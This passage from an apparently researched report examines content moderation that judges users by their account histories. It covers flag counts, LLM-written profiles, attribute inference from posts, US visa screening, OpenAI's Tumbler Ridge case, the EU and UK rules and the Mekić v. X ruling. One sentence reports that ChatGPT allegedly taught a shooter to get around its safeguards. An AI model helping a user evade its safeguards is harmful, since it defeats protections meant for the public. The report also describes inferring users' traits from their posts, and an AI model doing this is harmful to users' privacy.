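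These ratings measured agreement, while a moderator has to decide whether a post breaks a rule. All four models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. But Germani and Spitale name content moderation as one of the uses at risk, and Spitale said in a University of Zurich statement that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The mechanism would carry over easily to moderation. A model that knows an account has two flags for child-exploitation content might interpret the journalist's next sentence according to what it expects a person with those flags to mean.

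Information about the author can also prevent mistakes. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) asked language models to find anti-Semitic posts on Facebook and Telegram, and compared the results with and without the author's name and username. They reasoned that the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly, often reports on anti-Semitic incidents but is very unlikely to express anti-Semitic views. A model that sees only the text could mistake quotations in its posts for the weekly's own opinion.

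| Model | Precision without name | Precision with name | Recall without name | Recall with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70b | 68% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 32b | 76% | 76% | 78% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31b | 87% | 86% | 78% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 49% | 50% | 66% | 52% |

The paper describes the fall in false positives as drastic, but for these models precision changed by at most four points. Recall rose more in one case, and the smallest model got much worse. Gemma 4, which matched the best overall score in the study, did almost as well without the names. Stronger models may be able to infer more from the text alone, but four models are too few to be sure.

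An author's name helps only if the model recognizes it. A newspaper's account or a famous reporter would get the benefit of the doubt when quoting a slogan, but a freelance journalist with 900 followers who quotes the same slogan probably would not.

### What an author's history is good for

Some posts, most clearly those that use reclaimed slurs, cannot be judged correctly without knowing something about the author. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current AI systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and annotated by members of the communities concerned. None of the systems' judgments reliably matched the annotators', and all the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Giving the systems explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions.

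The annotators had been told to assume that the author belonged to the group. The models could not know whether that was true, and the text often didn't show it. A longer posting history might, but then the platform would be guessing users' race or sexuality to decide whether they may use a word, and many users would find that worse than a wrongful removal.

An author's record can also reveal sarcasm. "What a thoughtful article" is praise from most readers but mockery from someone who has attacked the writer for weeks. Mishra and colleagues note that information about users had already improved sarcasm detection. The record can also settle whether a post is a threat. A moderator who knew about the banned Instagram user's earlier abuse of the journalist would find it harder to take his bullseye for a joke. Harassment may consist entirely of messages that would each be harmless alone, such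 as twenty remarks in a month about where somebody was seen that day.

These are strong arguments, and a rule barring moderators from looking beyond a single post would protect many stalkers. But in each case the useful information is what the person wrote before and to whom. A count of earlier flags leaves that out and shows only how often a classifier or moderator objected, including when they were wrong.

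Earlier posts can also correct the record. If a moderator opens the journalist's flagged posts to see whether she has a history of sharing abuse material, he will see that she was reporting on a bill as it moved through the legislature. If he sees only "three previous violations: child safety", he will probably remove the fourth post.

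## Profiles drawn from a whole posting history and used outside the platform

A moderator rarely has time to read everything an author has posted. A language model can read it all in seconds and directly produce a judgment about the person, such as a paragraph of description or a risk rating, without anyone counting violations.

Building such a profile takes few steps. Software collects the account's posts, and perhaps its replies, likes and profile text. It passes them to a model with a question, such as whether the user is a danger to children, and the model writes an answer. The journalist's 4,000 posts, at 40 words each, come to 160,000 words, which several current models can process at once. For longer histories, the model can summarise the posts in batches and then summarise the summaries.

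The answer can mislead even if all of it is true. Suppose the model writes that she often discusses child-abuse images and quotes people who oppose laws against them. She does this because she covers the bill, but a moderator who has the summary has no reason to open her posts and find that out.

To contest the summary, she would first have to find out that it exists and work out which of her 4,000 posts it was based on.

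### Summaries for moderators

Reddit's volunteer moderators already judge people by their histories. Users can hide some or all of their activity from visitors to their profile, but Social Media Today reports that moderators still see everything for 28 days after a user posts, comments or writes to them. According to PPC Land, some moderators think this is too little, because bot farms buy old accounts in bulk and hide the histories that would expose them. One suggested letting only accounts more than a year old hide anything. These moderators have a point, since a bought account may look suspicious only when somebody reads its posts together.

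A third-party app saves Reddit's moderators some of this reading. When a user writes to them, the app sends a summary with the user's recently removed comments, any moderator notes and, if the moderators want, up to three recent posts. The moderators draw their own conclusions from this material.

Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) compiles Reddit's announcements from March to November 2026. It describes Reddit's own AI summaries of products, trends and community conversations, but none of individual users.

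Two of Reddit's newer moderation tools differ in what they judge. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Rules Hub judges posts, using AI to decide whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a community's rules, and moderators choose whether it removes the post or only flags it. Moderators can test a rule on sample posts first and later check a log to see why it was triggered.

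Reddit's adult content promoter filter, launched in April 2026, identifies users who promote adult content anywhere on Reddit, then holds or removes what they post in communities that have switched it on. Someone who promotes adult content in a community that allows it could therefore have a question about tomatoes held for review in a gardening community that uses the filter. Reddit says some promotion is "stealthy", and a harmless post can indeed be meant to draw people to the author's profile. Moderators can exempt users they have approved, which helps regulars but not newcomers.

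A model's descriptions of people based on their history can go wrong, as they did at the book app Fable, which used OpenAI's technology to write each user a playful summary of their reading in 2024. One summary called its subject a "diversity devotee", and another urged a reader to "surface for the occasional white author". Fable apologised, switched the feature off and removed its other AI tools.

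Nobody at Fable had asked for the summaries to judge readers, but some did. Those readers could complain because the app had shown them the summaries. If it had sent the summaries to a moderator instead, the readers would probably never have known.

### What models infer from ordinary posts

A summary can also include things the author never wrote, and a model needs no special training to infer them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints a typical prompt, adapted from earlier work by Staab and colleagues. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert investigator, shows it one person's Reddit comments and asks for its three best guesses at a trait. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) lists location, occupation and ethnicity among the traits models can infer this way. Models can also infer location from photos. In April 2025,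 people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly.

The most detailed recent test is *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It examined whether GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, could tell if people posting online were Republicans or Democrats.

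The first set of posts came from Debate.org, where 3,511 users had stated their party. The second came from Reddit, where users don't state one, so the researchers chose about 1,000 people from each of two partisan communities, taking those whose comments other members had consistently upvoted. Five human annotators checked the party labels using samples of comments, and their majority vote matched the labels 92% of the time. For each Reddit user, the researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from the whole site and joined those from the same community into one text, which gave about 23 texts per person.

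GPT-4o could infer little from single texts. On Reddit texts about subjects other than politics, its F1 was 0.61, where guessing would give 0.50, but F1 rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined its answers for each user. The best method was usually a majority vote among only the texts for which the model reported the highest confidence. On Debate.org the gain was smaller, from 0.62 to about 0.69.

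One would expect this from simple arithmetic. If a model is right about 60% of texts and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 23 texts is right about 84% of the time. A long history makes this kind of inference more reliable, but it makes a count of strikes less reliable, because a heavy poster collects more wrongful strikes.

On Debate.org, GPT-4o did nearly as well with texts about religion (0.74) as with texts about politics (0.75), and fairly well with science and health (about 0.7). It did worse with sports, music, fashion and films. The models were also more confident when a text contained words with political associations, including Taylor Swift and Tesla as well as abortion and taxes. Accuracy stayed high after Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that might contain open political argument.

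*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used much simpler classifiers on Reddit comments, and these could also often beat a naive guess at the author's gender, country or personality type, depending on the trait and the subject. The person asking may not need to supply any posts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gave models with web access only a username, and the models inferred the user's demographics with moderate to high accuracy.

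Traits are probably harder to infer from real accounts than these tests suggest. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that many experiments use clean, curated text deliberately filled with sensitive information, while ordinary posts are noisy and often irrelevant to the trait being inferred. The Reddit users in Lee's test were popular members of partisan communities, split evenly between two parties, so the test left out everyone with mixed views or none. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and current models would probably do better on the same posts.

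Accuracy on an evenly split sample is also a poor guide to how well a model identifies rare traits, for the same reason that flags for rare offences are often wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time about an illness that 5% of people have, only 17% of the people it flags are ill. A platform or insurer that acted on these flags would usually be wrong, and the people affected would not know why it was treating them differently.

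Users can do little to prevent such inferences. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight personal details so that people can remove them before sending a message. That helps with a street name, but most people would not think to remove a mention of a singer.

Even a correct guess about an author is not evidence that they broke a rule, but it could still affect how a model judges their posts. The models that Germani and Spitale tested rated the same statement differently when told that a Chinese person had written it.

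### Screening by the US government

People who read a profile outside the platform have a different question from a moderator, who wants to know whether a post breaks the site's rules. An immigration officer, for example, wants to know whether a person should be allowed into the country.

US law lets officers refuse a visa because of past events or predictions about what an applicant might do. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) gives as examples two or more criminal convictions with total sentences of at least five years, and a finding that the applicant is "likely to engage after entry in any terrorist activity." Social media posts mostly matter for predictions. Officers may also revoke a visa at any time at their discretion, and someone already in the country on a temporary visa may then face deportation.

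In 2025, the Departments of State and Homeland Security monitored thousands of people they accused of misusing their visas, under a policy known as "Catch and Revoke". The government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that officials have confirmed the program uses AI and aims to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas. Officials have said little about how the AI works, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it scores single posts or whole accounts, or how often it is wrong.

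The screening has spread to more people since then.

| When | Who | What the government requires or does |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Applicants for student and exchange visas (F, M and J) | Officers vet their social media |
| December 2025 | Applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas, and their dependents | They must make their profiles public |
| December 2025 (proposal) | Visitors from 42 countries who need no visa | They would have to list the accounts they used in the past five years |
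| 30 March 2026 | Further groups, including religious workers and fiancé(e)s of US citizens | Officers screen their profiles |

The State Department said the H-1B rule would help it identify threats to national security or public safety. But according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026), the screening focused on people who had worked in fields such as misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation.

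The government doesn't need platforms to hand over their labels or strikes, because it reads the posts itself. A post that broke no rule on the site where it appeared can therefore still count against its author years later. Software that flags support for Hamas could also misread a student who quotes a Hamas statement in order to condemn it, just as a hate-speech model can mistake a newspaper's quotations for the newspaper's own views. The State Department says consular officers use their own judgment and make the final decision. How much this protects the student depends on whether the officer reads the post itself or relies on the flag.

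Visa applicants generally can't challenge an officer's final decision in federal court. That may be one reason organisations in the United States have brought much of the litigation, with mixed results. In June 2025, a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge by two documentary film organisations to the rule that applicants must disclose their social media accounts. As Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) explains, the court found that the organisations had not shown that winning would repair any harm to them. It did not decide whether the rule was lawful.

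Three labor unions, including the United Automobile Workers, have sued to end "Catch and Revoke". In another case, over visa revocations for pro-Palestinian speech, the plaintiffs asked Judge Young to forbid further such revocations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that they also wanted the State Department to tell people when speech or protest had played a part in losing a visa. Those people would then know that somebody had judged them and why, unlike a user with a hidden label.

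The challengers' clearest success has been against a policy based on people's jobs. The State Department announced it in May 2025, telling officers to look for work in content moderation, or other work on social media that the administration considers censorship. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers challenging the policy, says the government extended it that December to permanent residents, who could be deported. On 14 July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* (2026). His order covers only that policy, so it does not stop officers from reading other applicants' posts.

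### AI companies and the police

Companies that run chatbots also flag their users, and a flag can lead to a call to the police. The case for calling is stronger here than on a social network, where classmates or relatives may also see a threat. The company may be the only one that ever sees a threat made in a private chat.

In February 2026, a teenager who had used ChatGPT carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canada's history. The province has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that the company's safety systems had flagged the shooter's account months earlier (The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*, 2026). According to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the complaint centers on OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities.

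In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reported for NPR that other lawsuits allege OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims.

Altman apologised publicly after the shooting, and the company promised to reform its safety practices. The province's suit alleges that the company never delivered those reforms, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Later in September, the Canadian government said that a further report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) recounts that an American journalist had obtained some of the shooter's conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to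 get around its safeguards. If so, a lack of later flags on such an account would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

A missed warning can cost lives, but if a company sent every flag to the police, most would be false alarms because attackers are extremely rare. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom will go on to attack somebody. Its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others. Even this excellent classifier would produce about 10,000 wrong flags, so fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be dangerous. The police would spend nearly all their time visiting novelists, worried parents and people in despair, some of whom would then stop talking to anyone.

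Human review changes these numbers a great deal. If reviewers read the conversations, discard 99% of the wrong flags and keep all the right ones, the company refers about 190 people to the police, and nearly half of them are dangerous. Few people would object to calling the police at those odds. Real reviewers would also discard some of the right flags, and how many of these mistakes are acceptable depends on how much a referral harms an innocent person. A quiet check by a trained officer does far less harm than an armed raid.

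If the lawsuits about Tumbler Ridge are right, the classifier worked, and the people who recommended calling the police did their job. The failure came afterwards, so a more sensitive classifier would not have prevented it. To prevent it, the company would have needed a written standard for when to call the police and a rule about who may overrule the people who have read the chats.

The standard must also require more evidence than the original flag provides. A classifier built to stop a harmful answer or remove a post responds to what a text contains. Whether the author is about to hurt somebody depends on other things, such as whether they name a target or a date, have a weapon, or return to the plan week after week. Reviewers can look for these signs in the rest of the user's conversations. This is the best use of a whole history, because the reviewers are testing one urgent suspicion,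 and what they find can clear the user as well as incriminate them.

The journalist might need that second possibility if she were writing an article about the police unit that hunts people who trade abuse images, and asked a chatbot how those people avoid detection. Her chats would also contain her draft, but the police would not see it if the company sent them only the flag.

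## What platforms gain by judging accounts

A man on a gaming service sends friendly messages to forty girls he does not know. He asks each one about school, then whether her parents read her messages, then whether she would like to talk on another app. A classifier that scores messages one at a time will probably pass nearly all of them, because a classmate might ask the same things. Together, the forty conversations are strong evidence of grooming, which means winning a child's trust to abuse her. A platform can find that evidence only by looking across the sender's conversations.

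### Harm spread over many posts

A comment like "Great video, check my profile" is harmless on its own but becomes spam when one account posts it 5,000 times. Someone who returns after a ban breaks the rules by coming back, even if nothing they write is objectionable.

Campaigns are harder to recognise, because fans and critics also post in waves. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined abuse in communities devoted to otome games, which are romance games written mainly for women. The researchers grouped toxic posts into clusters and found that 92% of the large, short-lived clusters targeted the games' developers. They also found that the same group of accounts had posted in six of those clusters. Several accounts had opened shortly before an outbreak of abuse, posted heavily only while it lasted, and used nearly identical text.

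No single post would have revealed any of this. But one of the accounts that connected the most clusters belonged to a verified influencer with more than 2,000 followers. The influencer might have been directing the campaigns or might simply comment on every controversy, and a map of who posted where would look the same in both cases. The researchers had to review accounts by hand to separate suspicious ones from passionate fans who also post a lot. New accounts and copied text are much better evidence of a campaign than how much an account posts or how many clusters it connects.

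### How much comes from a few accounts

Platforms also judge accounts because a few accounts cause much of the trouble. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. About 0.3% of them, or 2,107 people, shared 80% of the links to fake-news sites. The researchers saw no sign that these people used bots. They seem to have persistently retweeted by hand.

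The pattern also appears on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), ten accounts there produced 141,258 toxic, manipulative or malicious items, or 20.5% of the total. Software can post without getting tired, so this is weak evidence of how concentrated human abuse is. But it does illustrate a problem with counting harmful items. The account with the most had 22,447, which was only 35% of its output. Two others in the top ten had fewer, but 94% to 99% of their output was harmful.

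High posting volume alone can concentrate violations in a few accounts. Suppose everyone on a platform breaks the rules at the same rate per post, and one user in a hundred posts 20 times as much as the others. That 1% will commit about 17% of the violations. The ratio estimate described earlier corrects for this.

How much a platform gains by banning people depends heavily on how concentrated illegal posting is among its users. If a tenth of users post 80% of the illegal material, banning them removes 80% of it, but if all users are about equally likely to post it, banning a tenth removes about 10%.

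Outsiders mostly do not know whether illegal posts come mainly from a small group of users or from users in general. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) had so little data on this that it tested several assumptions. In one, every user had roughly a 1% chance of posting something illegal, and in another, a tenth of users formed a high-risk group. The choice of assumption did not significantly change the estimates of how much takedowns reduce the amount of illegal content, but it would matter a great deal for a policy of banning accounts.

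Account penalties may also fall on the wrong people. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) checked the status of its sampled accounts in November 2024. It classed 0.5% of the accounts as moderated (0.4% temporarily and 0.1% permanently) and found that these users had been no more toxic than everyone else. Bluesky may have acted against them for spam or impersonation, which a measure of toxicity would miss. Users can also deactivate their own accounts, so some of the 0.4% may not have been penalized.

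### Suspension under the Digital Services Act

EU law requires platforms to judge accounts when it comes to illegal content. Article 23 of the DSA, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". Platforms must warn users first and suspend them for "a reasonable period of time". Micro and small companies are exempt.

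The duty covers only manifestly illegal content, which the law's preamble defines as content that a layperson can tell is illegal without any substantive analysis. Most content that earns a strike, such as nudity, spam or rudeness, is legal. The article requires a temporary suspension, so a platform that permanently closes an account is relying on its own terms. Under the preamble, platforms may be stricter about serious crimes such as child sexual abuse material.

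Platforms must also decide case by case, as legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms* sets out. They have to consider at least four things:

1. the absolute number of manifestly illegal items the user posted in a given period;
2. their share of everything the user posted in that period;
3. how serious the misuse was, including its consequences;
4. the user's intention, where the platform can identify it.

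Suppose two sellers on a marketplace each list 40 counterfeit watches in a month. One has 10,000 other listings from dozens of suppliers, and the other sells nothing else. The second factor, the share of listings that are counterfeit, separates them, and the fourth probably does too. Forty counterfeits are still a problem in the larger shop, which is why platforms must by law consider the number as well as the share.

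The journalist who covers the child-abuse bill would do well under this test. Only 15 of her 4,000 posts were flagged, less than 0.4%, her purpose is plain from the articles she links to, and a layperson would not find the posts illegal. A platform that counted strikes without weighing the share of posts flagged would not be applying the legal test.

The same four factors apply to people who flood a platform with manifestly unfounded complaints, the ground for the YouTube suspensions described earlier.

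### Britain's new measures

The United Kingdom is about to go further than the EU for one category of content. In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on measures that, according to the law firm Bates Wells, included bans for sharing child abuse material and a sanctions policy for all platforms. The consultation page, *Online Safety* (2025), now includes Ofcom's final decisions, dated 16 November 2026.

The government laid the measures before Parliament on the same day. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the online safety minister's statement, lists two that concern accounts. Platforms should ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content, and they should have "proportionate and effective policies" for sanctioning users who share other illegal content or content harmful to children. The measures could take effect in early 2027 at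 the soonest, because either House can object during a 40-day scrutiny period and the codes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them.

The government's publicity makes the rules sound more absolute than they are. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the culture department, says platforms "must boot predators off" as soon as those users share such material. But DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) describes the codes as recommended measures for complying with duties under the Online Safety Act. Companies may use other measures if they can show that these work.

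A ban after one offence is easy to defend when the offence is certain, but the package relies on two kinds of detection that differ greatly in certainty. Hash matching compares an upload with a database of known abuse images, so a match is very strong evidence about the image. The new codes also recommend technology that looks for abuse images nobody has identified before. Its results are estimates, and it could wrongly flag a photograph that a parent sends to a doctor. A platform that banned an account on such an estimate, without a person checking, would be imposing its heaviest penalty on much weaker evidence than a hash match.

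A platform can be certain that an image shows child abuse and still not know why a user shared it. Facebook reported in 2021 that it had studied 150 accounts it had referred to the American clearing house for child-exploitation reports. It estimated that more than 75% of the users had not meant to harm a child, and that many had shared the material out of outrage or as a bad joke. Sharing it still harms the child shown, and a ban may be right for these users too, but "predators" is the wrong word for most of the people studied. Facebook also found that copies of six videos made up more than half of what it had reported over two months. Blocking those videos everywhere required no judgment about the people who shared them.

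The British package partly avoids the need to judge suspected groomers. Services must already take steps to stop strangers from contacting children. If a service does not apply these steps to every user, the updated codes tell it to use highly effective age checks to find the accounts that need protecting. A man who tried to start conversations with forty children would be unable to start most of them, and nobody would need to work out what he intended.

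### Whether penalties change what people do

A ban stops someone from posting, at least until they open another account, whether or not it changes their mind. Milder penalties are useful mainly if people change their behavior in response.

Meta based its 2023 strike reform, described earlier, on the belief that most people stop breaking the rules after a warning. It said that nearly 80% of people with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days. The figure is encouraging but is weak evidence that warnings work, because Meta gave no figure for similar people who had not received one. Some of the strikes were also mistakes, so some people with strikes had not broken the rules in the first place.

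An experiment on Twitter gives better evidence. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2023) found about 4,300 people who used hateful language and followed somebody whom Twitter had recently suspended. From accounts they had set up, the researchers sent most of these people a public message pointing out the suspension and warning that they could lose their own accounts for using hateful language. They sent the rest nothing. Over the next week, the warnings reduced the share of hateful tweets by up to 10%, and by 15% to 20% when the wording was more polite. The effect faded within a month.

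This gives some support to account penalties, since the threat worked by reminding people that they could lose an account. It also suggests that a platform does not need to suspend accounts very often. The messages came from strangers who could not suspend anyone, so a warning from the platform itself might have a larger effect.

Demoting an account reduces the reach of its posts, which is easier to measure than a change in conduct. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) studied Facebook groups and websites that had repeatedly shared stories rated false by fact-checkers. Engagement per post fell significantly after they shared two or more false links, which is consistent with Facebook reducing their distribution. Reduced distribution may well have limited the spread of false stories, but the drop in engagement is not evidence that the people behind the groups became more careful. Meta has since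 ended these penalties and its fact-checking programme in the United States.

### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

The best evidence on acting against a single post comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023). Cheng, who had led the trolling studies described earlier, was by then at Meta. The paper uses 412 million public comments by American adults from the summer of 2022 and examines one classifier, which scores comments for violence and incitement.

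Facebook had set two thresholds for this classifier. When a comment scored above the lower one, Facebook hid it, so people saw it only if they chose to display all comments. When a comment scored above the higher one, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. If the author had recently broken the rules once before, Facebook also blocked them from posting for 24 hours.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing comments just above a threshold with comments just below it. These comments are almost the same, and so are their authors, but Facebook treats them differently. Comparing deleted comments with all others would be useless, because people who write threats differ from people who don't. The researchers considered comments within five percentage points of a threshold and gave the closest ones the most weight.

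The design here is "fuzzy", because the score did not fully decide the outcome. Users could report a comment below the line, and other systems could spare one above it. To correct for this, the researchers divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

In a hypothetical example, Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the line and 70% just above it, and later violations fall from 0.23 per author just below the line to 0.17 just above it. Crossing the line leads to deletion for only an additional 50% of authors, so the drop of 0.06 means that deletion reduced later violations by an average of 0.12 for each author it affected.

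In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than people just below the deletion threshold, who averaged 0.23. They also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments than that group's average of 13. The drop in commenting shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero after three weeks, but the drop in violations lasted for the full 28 days of the study.

Deletion also affected people whom Facebook had not penalized. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting one comment prevented about 0.95 later violations in the thread, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the deletion threshold. When the researchers left out the original commenter, the drop was still 0.88. So most of the benefit came from stopping a quarrel before others joined in, which penalizing the original commenter's account could not have done as quickly. The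 researchers found no significant effect in longer threads.

Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on the commenter's later violations. Among some 720,000 first-time offenders, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.007 violations per person over the next week, and the margin of error excluded any drop larger than about 0.011. Hidden comments reach fewer people, which may be reason enough to hide them. But the commenters got no warning, and a penalty that people don't know about cannot deter them. Hidden labels on accounts cannot deter people for the same reason.

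The 24-hour suspension added no clear deterrent either. Repeat offenders had 0.11 fewer violations in the following week, not counting the day of the suspension, and first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer. Over 28 days, the reduction was larger for repeat offenders (0.28) than for first-time offenders (0.19), but the margins of error overlap widely. The two groups also contain different people, so comparing them does not isolate the suspension's effect.

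These findings strongly support dealing with the post and telling the author, but they do not show that a platform could stop judging accounts. Facebook warned people whose comments it deleted that it might restrict their accounts if it happened again, so the effect of deletion may depend partly on that threat. Some authors may also have learned only to avoid the words that trigger the classifier, which would look the same in the data as better behaviour. The results cover one policy in one country, and only comments near the thresholds. They may also understate the effect of deletion, because Facebook hid most of the comments just below the deletion line instead of leaving them alone.

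### Which harms need a judgment of the account

The case for judging accounts is strongest when a platform can find the harm only by looking at the account. It is much weaker when the platform already knows that a post breaks the rules and wants to keep the author from doing it again.

| Harm | Can one post reveal it? | When to act against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Insults, nudity, gory images | Yes | After warnings that the user received and could contest |
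| Credible death threats | Usually | At once, because the next step may be violence |
| Known child abuse images | Yes, by hash matching | At once, with a person checking the circumstances |
| Suspected new abuse images | Only as a guess | After a person has confirmed what the image shows |
| Grooming and stalking | Rarely | As soon as the messages together show a pattern |
| Spam and fake networks | Rarely | As soon as copied text, timing or shared control shows it |
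| Return after a ban | No | When the link is sound and the original ban was right |

For the harms in the bottom three rows, the evidence is what the accounts did, such as whom they wrote to and what they copied, rather than how many times they were flagged before.

Platforms can most easily do without judging the author when dealing with insults and similar offences, at least at first. Deleting posts with a warning roughly halved violations among first-time offenders on Facebook. It is reasonable to penalise someone who ignores several warnings, and the EU requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. There is no comparable support for responding to one insult by lowering the reach of everything the person writes.

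Platforms also judge accounts to save money. A ban, like the account labels described earlier, spares the company from judging thousands of posts one by one. Banning a spammer harms nobody, but banning someone like the journalist harms her while saving the company the same money.

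## What data-protection law and the courts say

European law lets platforms judge accounts, and the Digital Services Act requires them to do so for users who keep posting manifestly illegal content. Platforms must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers almost anything a company records about a user, including its opinions of them. Courts in Amsterdam have considered how this applies to a hidden restriction, in a dispute that began with one post on X and lasted two and a half years.

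### One flagged post

Danny Mekić is a journalist and privacy activist who was writing a doctoral thesis on automated decisions. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link on X to a story by the Dutch broadcaster NOS about an EU plan to scan private chats for child-abuse images. His post quoted a critic of the plan and repeated the headline, which contained the Dutch word *kinderporno*. X's detection software flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account.

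X later acknowledged that it had stopped suggesting his name to people who wanted to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and kept them out of the timelines of people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about any of this, and he found out from other users who could not find him.

On 13 October he asked X for the data it held about the restriction, and two days later he sent a longer list of questions. X reviewed the post on 16 October, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. X first answered his request on 14 November, referring him to parts of its privacy policy. He went to court three days later. X's lawyers did not identify the post until January 2024.

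In an email in the court record, X said that its software looks for posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation, and that flagging a post can lead to "temporary account-level restrictions". X added that it had safeguards to avoid this when the author is a journalist or researcher, but Mekić was both a journalist and a researcher.

He saw the matter as one of principle, according to Leiden University (2025), and brought two cases, one about his personal data and the other about his contract with X and the DSA.

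### What the GDPR requires

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling to include using software to evaluate a person's reliability, interests or behaviour. A reputation score is clearly profiling because it evaluates the person. A score for a single post is not obviously profiling, because it evaluates a text, even though the post is personal data. The label on Mekić's account falls in between, since X attached it to him because of how its software classified one text.

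Under the general principles in Article 5, companies must process data fairly and openly, collect it for specified purposes, hold no more than they need, keep it accurate and delete it when they no longer need it. Accuracy is the difficult requirement for moderation. If software flags a post on 11 October and a reviewer later clears it, a log entry recording the flag is still accurate, but a label marking the author as a child-safety risk is not. A platform could therefore argue for keeping the log entry for some time, but it would struggle to justify keeping the label.

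Under the right of access in Article 15, people can ask a company for a copy of their data and find out what it uses the data for, where the data came from and who has received it. If the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

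The article covers automated decisions whether or not they involve a profile. So if a platform's software restricts an author, the platform can't avoid the article by saying that it judged only a post.

### The ruling on Mekić's data

On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam district court held that X had made an automated decision with a significant effect on Mekić (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X had argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The court rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict the account. Human involvement would begin only when someone with the authority to change the decision reviewed it using all the relevant data.

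The court had good reason to reject X's argument firmly. People choose the thresholds of every moderation system, so if the court had accepted the argument, hardly any moderation decision would count as automated.

The court found the effect significant for two reasons. Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work. X might also have reported him to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child-exploitation reports, which could have led to a criminal complaint and to the United States refusing him entry.

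The second reason is weaker than the first. X denied reporting him, and the court found no evidence that it had. But under the European guidelines the court applied, the test is whether a decision has the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, so a serious risk can be enough.

The court accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform and did not fault it for restricting the account while it investigated. But it found that X should have told Mekić about the restriction when imposing it and explained the possible consequences, so that he had a chance to object. The ruling is therefore weaker support for separating posts from authors than it may seem, because X may still let a flag on a post affect the account for a few days as long as it tells the user.

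X also had to explain its decision, including the factors it had considered, in a way that would help Mekić contest it. The court rejected two of X's arguments. X had pointed to its downloadable data archive, but the archive appeared to cover what the user had done on the account more than what X had done with his data. X had also invoked trade secrets without explaining which data they covered. The court noted that Mekić had not asked for the algorithm and had no right to it under an access request.

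Mekić had made several specific requests, and the court refused three of them:

- He wanted to know which organisations had contacted X about his restriction. He mentioned a human rights organisation, but X denied the contact and the court found too little evidence of it.
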